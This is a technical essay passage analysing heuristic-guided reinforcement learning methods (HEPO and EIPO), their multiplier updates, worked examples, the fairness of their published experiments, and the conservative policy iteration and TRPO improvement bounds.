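The algorithm finds a policy for the current α and then adjusts α, whereas the original problem is to find the best policy that meets the constraint. The two can have different optimal values, and the difference is called the duality gap. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that TGRL's version has no gap if the task reward and the imitation term are bounded. The result applies only to exact solutions, so it doesn't show that a neural network trained by gradient steps will reach one.

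### One round of training

Lee and colleagues train π and π_H at the same time with PPO. Each round has four steps:

1. π collects half of the trajectories and π_H collects the other half. The total is the same as for ordinary PPO.
2. The program estimates advantages for the task reward and the heuristic reward separately. With two policies and two rewards, this takes four value functions.
3. PPO updates π using (1 + α)A_r + A_h, where A_r and A_h are the advantages for the two rewards, and updates π_H using A_h alone. Both updates use all the trajectories.
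4. The program refits the value functions and updates α.

Keeping the two rewards separate prevents changes in α from making the value functions out of date. Chen and colleagues found that a value function for the combined reward was hard to fit while α kept changing, so they replaced it with an approximation that leaves out α.

The performance difference lemma lets each policy learn from the other's data. It expresses a new policy's gain over an old one in terms of the old policy's advantages. HEPO adds the new policy's gains over the old π and the old π_H, which doesn't change which policy is best because the old policies' returns are constants. It estimates each gain from the half of the data collected by that old policy, and weights each action by ρ, the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected it. PPO's clipping then limits how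 much the new policy can gain by moving away from the collecting policy.

In the pull-and-twist example, clipping lets π copy π_H where π_H does better. Suppose π_H pulls 90% of the time and π only 50%. For a recorded pull from π_H, ρ is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Pulling has a positive advantage and ρ is below the upper limit of 1.2, so the update makes π pull more often. If the percentages were reversed, ρ would be 1.8, which is above the limit, so a pull recorded by π_H would have no effect on π. Lee and colleagues state that the clipped averages are always lower bounds on the true objectives, but PPO's clipping doesn't ensure this in general.

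The data also supply two estimates of the gap that drives α. HEPO scores π's actions by π_H's task advantages, scores π_H's actions by π's task advantages, and combines the two:

gap estimate = ½(average of A_r of π_H over π's data − average of A_r of π over π_H's data)

For example, if the first average is 0.02 and the second is −0.01, the estimate is 0.015. The update omits the lemma's factor of 1/(1 − γ), but this omission matters less than it might seem, as the next example shows.

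### How α changes over four updates

Lee and colleagues found that the gradient for α could become extremely large. To stabilise it, they take the median of the last eight gap estimates and pass it to Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of gradients by their recent typical size. They start α at 0 and use a step size of 0.01.

Suppose the first four estimates of the gap are −0.20, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, so the policy starts below the baseline and overtakes it at the third update. The table compares plain gradient descent with HEPO's rule. For gradient descent, we use a step size of 0.5 to make the changes visible. For HEPO, we use Adam's default settings and take the median of all the estimates so far.

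| Update | Gap estimate | α, plain descent | Median so far | α, HEPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.100 | −0.20 | 0.010 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.150 | −0.15 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.10 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.050 | −0.025 | 0.037 |

With plain descent, α falls as soon as the policy overtakes the baseline, but with HEPO's rule it keeps rising at first, because the median still reflects the earlier shortfalls and Adam has built up momentum. If the gap stays at 0.15, α doesn't start to fall until the seventh update. This delay is a drawback of ignoring brief errors in the estimates.

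Adam also makes the size of the gap nearly irrelevant. A steady shortfall raises α by about 0.01 per update, whether the shortfall is 0.002 or 0.2. This is why the missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) does little harm, but it also limits how fast α can respond to a serious failure. After 1,000 updates, α can be at most about 10, which still gives the heuristic a weight of about 0.09. The weight falls below the cabinet task's limit of 0.01 only when α exceeds 99. Even with a baseline that opens the drawer, HEPO would need nearly 10,000 updates to reach that value, unless the designer first rescaled the heuristic.

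### Alternating rollouts in EIPO

EIPO uses the same reward, (1 + α)r + h, but only one policy collects data at a time. In one stage, π_J collects the trajectories used to improve π relative to π_J. In the other, π collects the trajectories used to improve π_J. EIPO switches stages when the current stage's objective stops improving, because Chen and colleagues found that switching after every iteration left both policies undertrained. It updates α only when the stage that improves π ends. In their experiments, α started at 0.5, which gave h an initial weight of 0.67 relative to r. They used a step size of 0.005 and clipped the estimated gap to between −0.05 and 0.05.

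This schedule relies on π and π_J being similar. The derivation assumes that they are identical at the start of the stage that improves π, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this. If π_J never goes to the right-hand side of the handle, its trajectories contain no data from there for improving π. HEPO collects data from both policies in every round, so at least half the data always comes from the policy it is updating. When Lee and colleagues gave HEPO an alternating schedule, performance dropped in the middle of training.

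EIPO's formulas also differ from HEPO's in how they score actions. When improving π on data from π_J, EIPO scores an action by r + h + αA_r, where A_r is the task advantage for π_J. This score includes the immediate r + h but no estimate of the r + h that the action leads to later. If an action yields −0.1 now and 1 two steps later, r + h is only −0.1. The task advantage makes up for this only partly, and only for task reward. EIPO also trains π with ordinary advantages when π collects the data, which should reduce the problem. HEPO uses ordinary advantages for both rewards throughout.

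### When the constraint has an effect

HEPO's constraint would be redundant if training were perfect, although it appears to be the source of HEPO's guarantee. The argument and example below are ours, not from the HEPO or EIPO papers.

Suppose π_H exactly maximises H and π exactly maximises J + H, with no constraint. Then:

J(π) + H(π) ≥ J(π_H) + H(π_H), because π is the best policy for J + H

J(π) − J(π_H) ≥ H(π_H) − H(π) ≥ 0, because π_H is the best policy for H

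With α = 0, the policy matches or beats the baseline. The same proof works for J + λH with any positive λ, so even with a badly chosen fixed weight, the best policy does at least as well as π_H on the task. The proof also holds when a neural network can represent only some policies, as long as π and π_H are each the best in the same set for their own objectives.

HEPO's constraint therefore matters only because training is imperfect. Suppose π falls short of the maximum of J + H by ε₁, and π_H falls short of the maximum of H by ε₂. The same steps then give

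J(π) ≥ J(π_H) − (ε₁ + ε₂)

These errors can be large compared with the task return. In the cabinet task, the hoverer's heuristic return is about 82, so a 1% error is about 0.82, which is more than the opener's entire task return of 0.61. A policy could therefore be within 1% of the best on the training objective and still earn no task return. A constraint on J can detect such a failure when the training objective does not show it.

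Detecting the failure doesn't always fix it. If π never earns any task reward, (1 + α)r is zero for every α, so raising α doesn't change the rewards in π's own data. The half of the data that π_H collected can still help, because it may contain successes for π to copy.

EIPO's constraint is different because it can change the best policy even when training is perfect. Suppose only three policies are available:

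| Policy | J | H | J + H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

C has the highest heuristic return, so it is π_H. HEPO requires a task return of at least 5, which all three policies satisfy, so it selects B, which has the highest J + H. B beats the baseline by 1, so the guarantee holds, but its task return is 4 lower than A's. With EIPO, π_J is A, and the constraint requires a task return of 10, which only A satisfies. EIPO reaches A only when α is above 1.25, so that (1 + α) × 10 exceeds (1 + α) × 6 + 9.

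So if π_J can learn the task well, EIPO's constraint is the better choice, because HEPO's may result in a policy only slightly better than π_H. HEPO's is better if π_J learns little and π_H learns a lot. If π_J had a task return of only 2 in this example, EIPO's constraint would allow all three policies, and both methods would pick B.

### A weak or moving baseline

A flawed heuristic can lower the baseline and mislead π at the same time. If the designer gives a distance term the wrong sign, π_H learns to move away from the cabinet and its task return is zero. The constraint then has no effect, so α stays at 0 and π trains on the flawed heuristic at full weight. The only protection left is the task reward in J + H, which doesn't help unless π earns some of it during training.

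Because π_H is still training, the return that π must match also changes. Suppose π_H opens the drawer often enough halfway through training to have a task return of 0.5, but later learns to hover and falls to 0.1. At the end, a policy with a task return of 0.2 satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π_H), even though training had already produced a much better policy. The designer can prevent this by saving the best version of π_H and using its return as a fixed requirement. The designer should measure that return again on new episodes, because the highest score in a noisy comparison is probably an overestimate. Shenfeld and colleagues' theory covers a changing baseline, but their result for the limit assumes that the baseline's task return converges.

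The π_H inside HEPO also differs from the policy that a separate run on the heuristic would produce. A separate run trains on a full batch of its own trajectories, while HEPO's π_H collects only half a batch and gets the rest from π. This may make π_H better or worse than the separately trained policy, so beating π_H doesn't guarantee beating the policy that a designer would compare against when choosing between the two methods.

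### Errors in the estimated gap

The update for α assumes that the value functions are accurate. HEPO fits these functions on pooled data from both policies, without correcting for which policy chose each action. In Lee and colleagues' equations, the task value functions for π and π_H use the same data and formula, and differ only in the earlier estimates they build on. With repeated fitting, both should approach the value of the mixed behaviour in the data.

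Suppose both policies visit a state equally often, and the drawer opens from there 74% of the time under π and 26% under π_H. Both value functions would approach 0.5. If π has an alternative to this state worth 0.6, the alternative has the higher estimated value, although π would earn 0.74 from this state. PPO also uses the observed rewards, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

The gap estimate is less sensitive to this mistake. If the two value functions are identical, their errors cancel when we sum the discounted one-step errors along each policy's trajectories and subtract one total from the other. The result is half the true gap, so it has the right sign, and its size has little effect on Adam's updates.

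But HEPO uses generalized advantage estimation, whose estimate for each step also includes errors from later steps. An error at a late step therefore counts up to about 17 times with γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95. For example, suppose π's action is better than π_H's behaviour by 0.1 at the first step and worse by 0.01 at step 100. The true gap in return is about +0.096, but the weighted total is 0.1 − 0.01 × 17 = −0.07, so α would rise even though π has the higher return.

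Setting κ to 0 for the gap estimate alone removes the repeated counting, but makes the estimate depend more on the value functions. If episodes are short enough to finish during data collection, it is simpler to compare the average task returns of π's half and π_H's half directly. Shenfeld and colleagues considered measuring returns this way but decided it would take too many trajectories, so they estimate the gap from stored data, correcting for the policies that collected it. If each policy runs 500 episodes and succeeds about 60% of the time, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 0.03, so one round can reveal a collapse but not a shortfall of 0.02.

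### Oscillation and the last policy

α can fail to converge even with exact measurements. In the example with policies A, B and C, EIPO's π_J might learn imperfectly and reach a task return of only 8. None of the three policies has a task return of exactly 8, but a mixture that chooses A or B at random at the start of each episode does. The mixture has a heuristic return of 4.5, so its J + H is 12.5, the highest possible under the constraint.

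The algorithm may not find the mixture. If α is 1.1, B has the highest return on (1 + α)J + H. B's task return is 2 below the baseline, so a step size of 0.1 raises α to 1.3. Now A has the highest return, and its task return is 2 above the baseline, so α falls back to 1.1. Training alternates between A and B forever. The average task return is 8, which satisfies the constraint, but if training stops on B, the final policy has a task return of 6.

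One remedy is to save several policies from training and pick one at random for each episode, which gives exactly their average return. This needs more storage, and half of the episodes would still run B. It is usually more practical to save policies regularly, test each one against the baseline, and keep the one with the highest task return, which in this example is A. A designer can also require a margin, such as J(π) ≥ J(π_H) + 0.05, so that small swings in return stay above the baseline. But if no policy can achieve the margin, α grows without limit and the heuristic eventually has no influence.

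Recent work on safe reinforcement learning tries to reduce the swings themselves. In that field, the constraint usually says that an expected cost, such as the number of collisions, must stay below a limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, trace much of the problem to delay. After a violation begins, the multiplier takes time to grow, and after it ends, the multiplier takes time to shrink. Their method adds a second term that responds at once. Applied to a baseline constraint, where the violation is v = J(π_H) − J(π), the policy update would use

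effective α = α + c·v/(‖∇v‖² + a small constant) whenever v > 0

where c is between 0 and 1 and ∇v is the gradient of the violation with respect to the policy's parameters. If the violation is 0.2, c is 0.5 and ‖∇v‖² is 0.5, the extra term is 0.2. HEPO's rule would need about 20 updates to raise α by that much. The extra term disappears as soon as the policy meets the constraint again.

Dividing by the squared gradient makes the correction stronger where the task return barely responds to changes in the policy, and weaker where a large step might overshoot. When the task reward is rare, the correction can become far too large. In the chain of 20 right moves, the expected gradient for the first move was 0.0000005, so dividing by its square would turn a tiny error in v into an enormous correction. Belouadah and colleagues clip and smooth the divisor's effect, and a designer with a rare task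 reward would certainly need to do the same. They tested the method on navigation and locomotion tasks with safety costs, so its value for heuristic rewards is still untested.

Their analysis also requires some policy to satisfy the constraint by a positive margin. HEPO's problem fails this condition if π_H is already the best policy for the task, because no policy can then beat it. Requiring only J(π) ≥ J(π_H) − 0.01 would restore the condition, but would allow the policy to do slightly worse than π_H.

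Another approach is to adjust the penalty within an episode. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) compares this with updating multipliers between episodes, as HEPO does between batches. It tests both methods on mobile phone networks, where base stations have an energy budget and users have a limit on how often they switch stations. The within-episode method keeps a running total of overspending, called a virtual queue, and updates the penalty at every step. The queue-based policy came close to its final performance after one training episode, but under tight budgets the penalty could build up too late. Updating the penalty this way suits a cost that accumulates gradually. It would be hard to use for the cabinet, because the task reward arrives only when the drawer opens and there is nothing to add to a running total before then.

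Jeong and colleagues also point out that a constraint on an expected value allows violations in individual episodes, so they enforce their budgets by blocking actions that would exceed them. A constraint to beat the baseline on average likewise allows the new policy to do worse in some episodes. Suppose the old controller opens every light drawer but no heavy ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A new policy that opens 40% of the light drawers and 80% of the heavy ones satisfies the constraint, because it raises the overall success rate from 50% to 60%, but it fails to open most of the light drawers. If this matters, the designer should impose a separate constraint for each kind of drawer, with its own multiplier.

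### Convergence and memory

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO has no proof of convergence to the optimal policy. The three-policy example shows a problem beyond the missing proof, since HEPO's objective ranks B above A even with perfect training. EIPO's constraint would lead to an optimal policy if π_J were optimal, but a designer who could train an optimal π_J wouldn't need the heuristic. HEPO draws on conservative policy iteration, which limits each update so that performance doesn't drop, but the proof for that method doesn't cover applying PPO's clipping to data from two policies.

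The guarantees for constrained methods in general are also limited. Belouadah and colleagues prove that their method approaches a point where the constraint nearly holds and no small change to the parameters improves the combined objective by much. Such a point can be far from the best policy. The bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

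Training two policies also takes more memory. This hardly matters for a small robot controller, but Lee and colleagues expect it to hinder the use of HEPO for large language models. Training typically takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 GB. A second model of the same size brings this to 224 GB, not counting any value networks.

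EIPO saves memory by letting both policies share most of one network, with separate output layers. An update to one policy can then damage the other, so Chen and colleagues train both in every stage, each on its own objective. Sharing layers might work for language models too, but a fixed baseline takes even fewer resources because there is no second policy to train. The designer can measure the current model's success rate on the training tasks once and use that rate as the requirement.

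## What the experiments show about beating the baseline

There is no proof for the full HEPO algorithm, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In the main test, Lee and colleagues trained controllers for 29 simulated robot tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym, where robots walk, fly or handle objects. The other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, where two robot hands cooperate to open doors, catch objects or pour from a kettle. The task reward measured progress or tracking accuracy for the walking and flying robots, and success for the hands and arms.

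The test compared HEPO with six alternatives: the heuristic reward alone, the task reward alone, the fixed mixture J + λH, potential-based shaping, HuRL and EIPO. With five runs per method on each task, the test included 1,015 training runs.

### Two ways to score a method

Task returns have different scales, so Lee and colleagues normalise them. A score of 0 means the method did as well as a random policy, and a score of 1 means it did as well as the policy trained on the heuristic alone. If these two policies have task returns of 0 and 0.5, a method with a return of 0.6 scores 1.2.

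The first measure is the interquartile mean, which pools a method's 145 scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the remaining 73. An ordinary mean can depend almost entirely on one task. In 2022, Chen and colleagues reported that EIPO averaged 436 over 30 Atari games, where a score of 1 means equal to PPO trained on the task reward alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, task-only PPO scored 0.2 points and EIPO scored 2,485, so that game contributed about 95% of the average.

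The interquartile mean ignores the worst quarter of runs, which matter most to someone who needs to beat a baseline. If all 36 of those runs had scored zero, the result would be the same.

The second measure is the probability of improvement. For each task, it pairs each of one method's five runs with each of another's and takes the share of the 25 pairs that the first method wins, counting ties as half a win. It then averages this share over the tasks. The size of each win has no effect. Suppose HEPO's five runs have returns of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the heuristic-only runs have 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. HEPO wins 15 of the 25 pairs, so its probability of improvement is 60%, even though both methods have an average return of 0.54.

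### Results on the 29 robot tasks

HEPO had the highest interquartile mean, and its probability of improvement over the heuristic-only policy was 62%, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. The mixture J + H scored slightly below the heuristic alone. EIPO and HuRL beat the task reward alone but not the heuristic alone, and potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. The heuristic-only policy was hard to beat because the benchmarks' designers had heavily engineered the heuristic rewards.

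A 62% probability of improvement is a tendency, not a guarantee. HEPO would reach 62% if it won every comparison on 18 tasks and lost every comparison on the other 11, but also if it won every comparison on seven tasks and tied on the other 22. A designer would much prefer the second pattern. The confidence interval doesn't provide a guarantee either. The usual method for calculating it resamples training runs on the same tasks, so it reflects luck in training but not how much the result might change on new tasks.

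Lee and colleagues claim in the abstract of the 2024 conference version that HEPO "consistently outperforms the heuristic policy, regardless of the heuristic rewards' quality". HEPO loses 38% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a loss, so "consistently" is too strong.

The 62% also doesn't measure how often HEPO satisfied its constraint, because the test compares HEPO with a heuristic-only policy from a separate run, not with the π_H inside HEPO. If the π_H inside HEPO reaches a task return of 0.4, π reaches 0.5 and the separate policy reaches 0.6, HEPO meets its constraint but loses the comparison. Testing the constraint would require the returns of both policies inside HEPO.

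On at least one task, Anymal, a higher task return may not mean better behaviour. Anymal is a four-legged robot that must follow a commanded velocity. In the published reward code, its task reward is minus the tracking error at each step, and the episode ends if the robot's body or knees hit the ground. At γ = 0.99, a robot that walks forever with an error of 0.1 per step has a return of −10, while a robot that has an error of 0.5 per step and falls after 20 steps has a higher return, about −9.1. This is the same flaw as in the example of the collision that ended an episode of penalties, but here the flaw is in J, so HEPO's constraint can't correct it. Whether it affected the published scores depends on how the evaluation added up the rewards.

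### How fair the comparisons were

Lee and colleagues searched for a weight for the mixture J + λH on three tasks (Ant, FrankaCabinet and AllegroHand), chose λ = 1, and used it on all 29 tasks. The mixture was sensitive to λ on each of the three, which they suggest may explain its poor overall result. The test therefore shows that HEPO beats the mixture when one weight is used for every task, but not that it would beat the mixture with a weight tuned for each task. HEPO may still need less tuning, since it performed well over a wide range of λ on the same three tasks.

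On some tasks, the methods were also more alike than their names suggest. For Ant, Humanoid and the two flying robots, the heuristic already contains the task reward as one of its terms. Apart from a special penalty when a walking robot falls, the heuristic is h = r + e, where e stands for all the extra terms. The rewards on these tasks are then:

| Method | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Heuristic only | r + e |
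| J + H with λ = 1 | 2r + e |
| HEPO | (2 + α)r + e |

A designer could reproduce part of HEPO's effect here by raising one coefficient in the heuristic. This overlap may also help explain why J + H and the heuristic alone scored similarly.

The comparison with potential-based shaping was much less fair because Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward as the potential Φ. That reward describes how good the current step looks, whereas a useful potential estimates future task return, such as the expected return of a trained π_H from each state.

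The formula given for this method, r_t + γh_{t+1} − h_t, has a further problem. The heuristic depends on the action as well as the state, so subtracting h_t turns its penalty for large movements into a bonus. If two motor commands lead to equally good results and one has a squared size of 2 instead of 1, the formula favors the larger one by c, the weight of the penalty. If the code follows this formula, the invariance theorem doesn't apply to it, and the method's poor score isn't evidence against potential-based shaping in general.

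HuRL had a similar disadvantage. It needs an estimate of the next state's value, but was given the heuristic reward for a single step. Lee and colleagues' formula for HuRL also keeps the original discount factor γ. If the code did the same, HuRL lost the shorter planning horizon that is the main reason to use it.

HuRL did better in a separate comparison on Sparse-Reacher, a robot-arm task with a rare reward. Lee and colleagues added HEPO to HuRL's own code, which uses soft actor-critic, an alternative to PPO that reuses stored experience. HEPO beat plain soft actor-critic but only matched HuRL. The comparison favoured HuRL because its developers had tuned it for this task, while HEPO kept its settings from the robot tests. Even so, the tie suggests that HuRL's result on the 29 tasks reflects the heuristic it received more than the method itself.

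### Rewards written by graduate students

Experts put much effort into the benchmark heuristics, which most designers can't match. To test HEPO with rougher rewards, Lee and colleagues asked 12 graduate students, whose experience of machine learning and robotics varied, to write heuristics for the cabinet task in a short time. Each student wrote a reward, trained a policy, looked at videos and learning curves, and revised the reward. During this process, one group trained with HEPO and the other with PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained policies with both HEPO and PPO using each student's final reward, with PPO receiving only the heuristic.

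The scores below are normalised as before, so a score of 1 matches PPO trained on the benchmark's own heuristic. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Probability of beating heuristic-only PPO | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| HEPO | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.94 (0.85–1.03) |
| PPO, heuristic only | 0.50 (0.49–0.51) | 0.44 (0.37–0.52) |
| HuRL | 0.33 (0.32–0.33) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
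| Potential-based shaping | 0.22 (0.21–0.22) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |

HEPO outperformed heuristic-only PPO on nine of the 12 rewards with no overlap between the two confidence intervals. Its interquartile mean was close to the level PPO reached with the expert-designed heuristic. HuRL and shaping have probabilities above zero despite scores of 0.00, probably because heuristic-only PPO also failed in many runs and the measure counts ties as half a win.

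The students' rewards had two kinds of flaw. Three used terms similar to the benchmark's but weighted them differently. One weighted the movement penalty at 1, compared with 7.5 in the original, according to Lee and colleagues. PPO fell below the benchmark level with all three, while HEPO came close to or exceeded it. Two others had the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. A badly weighted heuristic can still lead π_H to the drawer some of the time, which gives HEPO successes to learn from, but one with the wrong sign can produce a baseline that never succeeds.

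This is the strongest evidence for HEPO, but the study has no result for PPO trained on the sum of the task reward and the heuristic (J + H). HEPO trains on both rewards, while heuristic-only PPO trains on the task reward only if the student included it in the heuristic. Some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.94 may therefore come from adding the task reward, and a J + H result would have shown how much.

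The averages also combine the two groups of students, so they don't show whether HEPO helps when a designer has already tuned the reward for PPO. That matters because Booth and colleagues found that designers often overfit rewards to their algorithm.

The confidence intervals for the probabilities look too narrow. When two sets of five runs come from the same distribution, the share of pairwise comparisons that one set wins has a standard deviation of about 0.19. Averaging over 12 rewards reduces this to about 0.055, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.11, or somewhat less if many runs tie. The published interval for heuristic-only PPO against itself is ±0.01. HEPO would probably still show an advantage with wider intervals.

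HEPO's performance also depends on how good the heuristic is. Across the 12 rewards, its average performance had a correlation of 0.9 with that of heuristic-only PPO. With so few rewards, the standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.67 to 0.97, but the relationship is strong even at the low end. HEPO makes better use of a mediocre heuristic, but improving the heuristic is still worthwhile.

### Which parts of HEPO help

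To find out which design choices mattered, Lee and colleagues changed one part of HEPO at a time on Ant, FrankaCabinet and AllegroHand. When they replaced the baseline π_H with the task-only policy π_J, HEPO performed better than the task reward alone but notably worse than the original HEPO, and sometimes worse than the heuristic alone. This is consistent with the earlier discussion of weak baselines.

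After the mid-training drop described earlier, the alternating schedule never caught up with joint collection. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two policies' data differ too much.

They also varied the starting value of α and again found little effect. They present this as a test of α's learning rate, but they describe changing only the starting value. The effect of the step size, which limits how fast α can respond to a failure, remains unclear.

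None of these experiments isolates the effect of the constraint. HEPO differs from J + H both in adjusting α and in training on data from a second policy that follows the heuristic. The second difference could help even if α stayed fixed, because π can learn from successes it wouldn't have found by itself. Fixing α at 0 while keeping both policies would separate the two effects. If performance barely changed, most of the benefit would come from sharing data rather than from the constraint.

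### Earlier and later results on Atari games

The experiments with EIPO are somewhat better evidence that a constraint matters, though they used different tasks. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and about 49 million frames per run for most games. The heuristic was a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND). Adding this bonus to the game score gave a 49% probability of improvement over PPO trained on the score alone (95% interval 46% to 52%), so on balance the bonus made no difference. With EIPO, the probability rose to 65% (95% interval 62% to 67%).

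Two comparisons help to explain the gain. One alternative reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule, and EIPO had a 59% probability of beating it. The other trained two policies and kept them similar, but didn't require either to match the other's score. It did no better against task-only PPO than an ordinary bonus with normalised game scores, which suggests that EIPO's constraint contributed something beyond the second policy.

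Chen and colleagues also tuned the fixed weight separately for six games, trying five values in each. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the game score helped considerably in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. They report that EIPO outperformed the fixed mixture even with this tuning. HEPO's main test does not include an equivalent comparison.

EIPO didn't always beat its baseline either. Chen and colleagues write that it matched or outperformed task-only PPO in all games, but their results show a lower average score for EIPO in at least 12 of the 61. It scored 901 in Amidar, compared with 1,053 for task-only PPO, and 12,472 in Asterix, compared with 14,313. With about five runs each, many of these gaps could be noise, but the results don't support a claim about every game.

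On the 30 games where the plain RND bonus had beaten task-only PPO, EIPO's median score was 1.13 times the task-only level, compared with 1.22 for plain RND. Choosing the games this way favours RND, because some of its wins were probably luck. Still, the result is consistent with a small loss in score from limiting a bonus that already helps.

The gains were also less consistent with a different novelty bonus, the intrinsic curiosity module, which Chen and colleagues tested on six games without retuning EIPO. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the agent dies, so this bonus rewards dying. EIPO reduced the damage but didn't remove it. EIPO performed poorly in the driving game Enduro, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its inability to switch the bonus off completely. HEPO has the same limitation.

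Lee and colleagues later ran HEPO on Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the heuristic and EIPO's code as the starting point. HEPO scored higher than EIPO and reached the published final score of PPO with RND in a fifth of the frames, about 400 million instead of 2 billion. The result is impressive, but it covers only one game, and the 2-billion-frame score comes from an earlier paper rather than a run in the same code. EIPO was also not an especially strong method to compare against on this game, since it scored 2,485 in the 2022 experiments, while RND with normalised game scores reached 2,500 without any constraint.

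Hong and Agrawal co-wrote both the HEPO and EIPO papers, so even the comparison between the two methods isn't independent. A limited search found no replications, published criticisms or later comparisons of HEPO. Replication should be possible on modest hardware, since the code is public and Lee and colleagues state that each training run fits on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. Adding J + H to the student study would take 60 runs, with five per reward, and running HEPO with α fixed at 0 on the three ablation tasks would take another 15.

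## Limiting each update so that the policy does not get worse

HEPO and EIPO compare the policy with a baseline during training, but neither comes with a proof that the final policy beats it. Another approach is to start from the baseline and limit each update so that the return can't fall, which makes the final policy at least as good as the baseline. Researchers have proved that this works for very small updates. Common algorithms, including PPO, make much larger updates, so the proofs don't cover them.

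### Why data from the old policy can mislead

The performance difference lemma averages over the states that the new policy π′ visits, but before the switch the data come only from the old policy π. Algorithms therefore use an estimated gain, which scores the new policy's actions in the old policy's states:

G(π′) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[A_π(s, a)]

Here the states come from π's normalised occupancy measure and the actions from π′. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that such estimates can be good when the two policies lead to similar distributions of states.

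When they don't, G can have the wrong sign. Take the two-sided drawer again, with slightly different numbers. π always goes left, where the drawer opens half the time. On the right, a gentle pull would open it 60% of the time and a hard pull would jam it. π would pull gently there, so going right has an advantage of 0.1. Suppose π′ goes right and pulls hard. The hard pull has an advantage of −0.6, but π's data contain no visits to the right side, so G omits it and equals 0.1 (without discounting). The actual change in return is −0.5, because π′ never opens the drawer.

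### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford deal with this problem by changing the policy only slightly. Their method, conservative policy iteration, follows π′ with a small probability w at each step and π otherwise:

π_new = (1 − w)π + wπ′

In the example, the return of the mixed policy is 0.5 + 0.1w − 0.6w². The gain is proportional to w because the arm has to follow π′ only once to go right, while the loss is proportional to w² because the drawer jams only if the arm follows π′ twice in the same episode.

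| w | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.004 |
| 0.083 | 0.0083 | 0.0042 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

Any w below 1/6 improves the policy, and the best is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A designer wouldn't know the true loss, so Kakade and Langford prove a bound on it. In a slightly simplified form,

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ wG(π′) − w² · 2γB/(1 − γ)²

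where B is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′'s actions have in any single state. The right-hand side is highest at w = G(1 − γ)²/(4γB), where the guaranteed gain is G²(1 − γ)²/(8γB).

For the two-step drawer, the same proof gives a maximum loss of 1.2w², only twice the true loss. The guarantee is much weaker for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, G = 0.1 and B = 1, the best w is about 0.0000025 and the guaranteed gain per update is about 0.00000013. At that rate, raising the task return by 0.1 would take about 800,000 updates. Kakade and Langford state that their original bound is exact in a two-state example, so better algebra alone wouldn't solve this.

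Their full algorithm also allows for sampling error. It estimates the average advantage of π′ before each update and stops when the estimate is too small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update it makes improves the policy. But the designer can choose the states where episodes start, such as with the hand already on the handle. The guarantee then covers only the return from those states, and the return from the normal starting position could still fall.

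### The trust-region bound

Mixed policies are awkward for neural networks, because after 100 updates the program would have to store 101 networks. In their 2015 paper on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any new policy. They replaced w with a measure of how much the policy has changed. In one state, the KL divergence from π to π′ is the sum over actions of π(a | s) · log(π(a | s)/π′(a | s)), which is zero if the probabilities are the same. The bound is

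J(π′) ≥ J(π) + G(π′) − C·D_max

C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

where D_max is the largest KL divergence in any state, and A_max is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.

If π′ = π, then G and D_max are both zero and the right-hand side equals J(π). The policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore can't have a lower return than π. This argument requires the exact value of every advantage.

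With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, C is 39,600. An estimated gain of 0.1 therefore guarantees improvement only if D_max is below about 0.0000025. In the pull-and-twist example, raising the probability of pulling from 0.5 to 0.5011 reaches this limit. PPO's clipping allows a rise to about 0.6, which gives a KL divergence of 0.020 and a penalty of about 808. The task's return is between 0 and 1. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* uses a sharper inequality that would halve C, but the penalty would still be far larger than any possible gain.

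The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is the square of the effective horizon, which is 100 steps here. It allows for the possibility that one slightly different action leads the arm to states where its later actions are as bad as possible for the rest of the episode. Real arms can usually recover from a slightly wrong approach.

### What TRPO and PPO leave out

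Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty would make updates far too small, so TRPO departs from the theory. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence (0.01 in their experiments), applies this limit to the average over visited states instead of the maximum, and ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

A limit on the average KL divergence can still allow a large change in a rare state. Suppose π goes to the right side of the drawer in 1 episode in 1,000. An update raises this to 1 in 50 and also makes the arm pull hard there 60% of the time. The average KL divergence is about 0.009, which is within the limit, but on the right side it is 0.92. The estimated gain is 0.0015, but the return falls by 0.0053.

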